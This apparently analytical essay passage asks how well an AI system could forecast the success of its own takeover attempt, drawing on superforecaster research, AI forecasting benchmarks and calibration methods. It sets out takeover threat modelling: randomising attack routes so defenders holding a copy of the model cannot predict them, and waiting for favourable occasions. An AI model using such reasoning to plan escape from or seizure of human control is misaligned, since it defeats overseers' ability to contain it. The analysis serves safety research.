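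After the first year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. These teams beat all the other groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. The forecasters were selected on events that would never recur, yet they did well on different events the next year.

Some of the top 2% must have been lucky, so we would expect them to fall back a little. Tetlock gives a correlation of about 0.65 between a person's results in one year and the next. In a normal distribution, the top 2% are on average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, so a correlation of 0.65 would put them 1.57 above it a year later, which is better than about 94% of people. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters didn't fall back as expected in either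 of the next two years. About 70% of them kept that rank from one year to the next. But they had better teammates than before, so their results weren't due to individual skill alone.

Superforecasters could also tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

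The forecasters' results are the best evidence that judgement about one-time events is a general skill, and they support the view that an AI system could bring good judgement to its first takeover attempt. Although each event was new to the forecasters, they had seen hundreds of questions of the same kind.

### Choosing what to compare a takeover with

Most tournament questions closed within a year, and most had obvious precedents. For example, a forecaster asked whether a president will lose office by December can start from how often presidents have lost office over similar periods.

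An AI system could look for precedents for a takeover in the same way, but its estimate of the chance of success would depend on which ones it chose. About half of coup attempts succeed. Surprise worked in all 13 of the wars on Azar Gat's list, but the attackers clearly achieved their main aim in only four (31%). There has never been a lasting conquest of the whole world. Training in forecasting helps people adjust a starting figure but doesn't tell them which of these figures to start from.

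Forecasts also become less accurate over longer time spans. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts who made tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

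Some things can be predicted further ahead than others. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat other forecasters on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. A takeover would probably involve rapid change, so the specialists' success may not extend to it.

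AI has no comparable record. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After about five minutes of research, the system gave a 7% chance, because several difficult things would all have to go right. That seems a sensible approach, but nobody can score the answer for years.

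### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied whether good forecasters can also judge unprecedented risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022 and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%.

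Nobody can check those answers yet, but 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

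More recent forecasts have had the same fault. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of its examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics.

These failures may be less damning than they look. If AI progress in general is faster than expected, many forecasts about it will fail together. When every pair of $N$ errors has a correlation $\rho$, the average of the errors is only as informative as the average of

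$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, forty questions about AI provide about as much evidence as two unrelated questions. So the forecasters may have made one large mistake, and not forty small ones.

The other explanation is that their method doesn't suit the subject. Good forecasters usually start from the past and adjust a little. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, instructs its AI forecasters to give extra weight to the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. This works well for most questions but badly for a technology whose abilities keep doubling. A system that judged a takeover this way would probably underrate its chances, since every past year has ended with humans in charge.

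### When experience produces good intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is a joint paper by Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions are often right. They agreed that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The situation has to contain regular patterns, and the person has to have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-term political forecasts don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that feeling confident is no sign that an intuition is sound.

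Kahneman and Klein trust expert intuition only where the environment is regular and experts can learn from feedback. Hacking meets both conditions fairly well, because software behaves consistently and an agent soon sees whether an attack has worked. The world's reaction to a takeover probably meets neither. Superforecasters did well in a field where Kahneman and Klein would distrust intuition, but they relied on explicit reasoning and base rates, and revised their forecasts often.

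An AI system could also do better than human intuition where the patterns are weak. Kahneman and Klein accept that statistical methods can find weak patterns that people miss. But these methods need many past cases, and there have been no AI takeovers to learn from.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor in the early 20th century who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. An AI system that tests officials' loyalty might likewise make them suspicious of it and then conclude that they had been disloyal all along.

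### What one outcome says about a forecaster

Suppose a system estimates that a takeover attempt has a 95% chance of success, and the attempt fails. Failure had a probability of 5% if the true chance of success was 95%, and 10% if the true chance was 90%. The failure therefore favours 90% over 95% by only 2 to 1. A success would favour 95% by even less, about 1.06 to 1.

Suppose a system forecasts a 95% chance of success each time, when the true chance is always 90%. It would take about 145 such forecasts, on average, before the evidence favoured 90% over 95% by 20 to 1. No system will make 145 takeover attempts, so it can't fine-tune its confidence on them and has to rely on calibration learned from other questions.

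One failure can still expose gross overconfidence. If a system forecasts a 99% chance of success and fails, that failure was 50 times as likely if the true chance was 50% as it was if the forecast was right. But a system that learns of its overconfidence from its own failed takeover attempt may not be able to try again.

### How good AI forecasters are now

In 2024 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *ForecastBench* (2024) tested models on questions whose answers nobody knew yet, so the models couldn't have seen the answers in training, and the models did worse than superforecasters. In October 2025 the best model still had a worse Brier score than superforecasters, 0.101 compared with 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

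By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, thought several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI slightly above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern new, one-off events, so they are more relevant to a takeover than the test's other questions, which use data series such as share prices.

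But the superforecasters on this leaderboard last made forecasts in 2024, so FRI has to estimate statistically how they compare with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline does not change. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but FRI lists the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far mostly had the shortest time spans.

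*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different doubt. On market questions, the test shows entrants the current market price. Among entrants with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than if they had repeated that price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their similar scores may therefore mainly reflect skill at judging when to trust the market, and a secret takeover attempt would have no market price to go by.

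Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, answer the same new questions. The table gives the bots' average score per question. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
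| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The spring contest had 99 shared questions, and Metaculus's 95% confidence interval was −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots may already have been level with the professionals or slightly ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also reports no significant difference in the summer, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far below the top ten, so adding weaker forecasters did more harm than good, at least when all bots were weighted equally.

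In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, although its developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

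One win is weak evidence that this bot is the best forecaster. The start-up Preseen came third in the spring Cup and missed the top five in the summer, which suggests that luck plays a large part. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Together, the tests suggest that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people at questions that resolve within a few months.

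AI forecasters can also practise in a way that people can't. A developer can show a bot only the information available before some past event, record its forecast, erase its memory, change its instructions and try again, as many times as the developer wants, even though the event happened only once.

This kind of practice works only if the model doesn't already know the outcome from its training. Telling it to pretend not to know isn't enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models that pretended not to know an outcome still differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know. Developers could use old coups and surprise attacks if they had models that had never read about them. But each of these events happened in only one way, so a replay of 1940 can score a forecast of whether France will fall but can't show what France would have done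 if Germany had attacked differently.

### Predicting the results of one's own actions

A planner mostly needs to answer conditional questions, such as "If I do this, what will happen?" Astral Codex Ten reports that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

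Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose coups succeed 60% of the time against weak governments and 10% of the time against strong ones. If plotters launch 80% of their coups against weak governments, half of all coups succeed, so the correct forecast for "If there is a coup, will it succeed?" is 50%. But if only a fifth of governments are weak, a coup against a government picked at random has a 20% chance of success. An AI system that took the 50% as its own chance would be mistaking a correlation, which partly reflects plotters' preference for weak governments, for the effect of launching a coup.

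FRI is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, to measure this skill. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to find the real effect of the change. An AI system could practise causal forecasts in the same way. But a game has fixed rules, and the AI system wouldn't be playing against the governments it would have to defeat in a takeover.

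Opponents make matters harder because they respond to the planner's judgement, whereas in most forecasting tournaments the outcome doesn't depend on what the forecaster thinks. Suppose an attacker can use route A, which works 75% of the time if unguarded, or route B, which works 70% of the time if unguarded. Either route works only 20% of the time if the defenders guard it. An attacker with perfectly accurate estimates would pick A, but defenders who can work this out will guard A and reduce the attacker's chance to 20%. The attacker does better to choose at random with nearly equal odds, which gives it about a 46% chance whichever route the defenders guard. Defenders who have a copy of the attacker's model would be well placed to predict a fixed choice, but not a random one.

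Good forecasts can still be valuable to a system that can't control events. FutureSearch, which finished fifth in the summer Cup, had earned about 6% since June on $100,000 by betting on a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Luck and large risks probably contributed, since the gain required nearly sixteen doublings and was the sixth-best return in the market's history.

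A system also has to act on what it believes. Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for checking AI agents' behaviour, had 56 agents bet on World Cup football matches. It reported in a press release that the agents bet against the outcome their reasoning most supported in 24% of cases. Some of those bets may have been sensible, since a team with a 40% chance is worth backing if the market price implies 20%. Stronger evidence is that 68% of the agents would have made more money by matching the size of their bets to their stated probabilities.

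### Knowing when not to act

Calibration and the ability to tell good occasions from bad ones would affect a takeover attempt differently. Suppose a system could attempt a takeover on any of 100 occasions, with an 80% chance of success on ten of them and a 10% chance on the other 90, so the average is 17%. The system acts as soon as it estimates a chance above 51%, the minimum from the earlier example with a 1% risk of shutdown per period.

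| Kind of system | Estimate | What it does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, can't tell occasions apart | 60% every time | Acts on the first occasion | 17% |
| Calibrated, can't tell occasions apart | 17% every time | Never acts | None |
| Calibrated, can tell occasions apart | 80% or 10% | Waits for a good occasion | 80% |

Calibration alone would stop a system from making a takeover attempt that would probably fail. To be likely to succeed, the system must also recognise good occasions. Calibration would make people safer from reckless systems, but it would also prevent failed attempts that might have warned them about more capable ones.

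Calibration is probably the easier of the two to improve. Developers can correct a forecaster's bias with a method called Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to its past results and replaces each forecast $p$ with a new one, $p'$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%, and one of 60% becomes 55%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus found this kind of correction improved its bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average.

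The correction can't help a system tell better occasions from worse ones, because it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged when $b$ is positive. It also assumes that the system is biased about takeovers in the same way as about the questions used to fit the correction. Models have overestimated their own success at programming, for example, but they might be more or less overconfident about a takeover, and no past results could show which.
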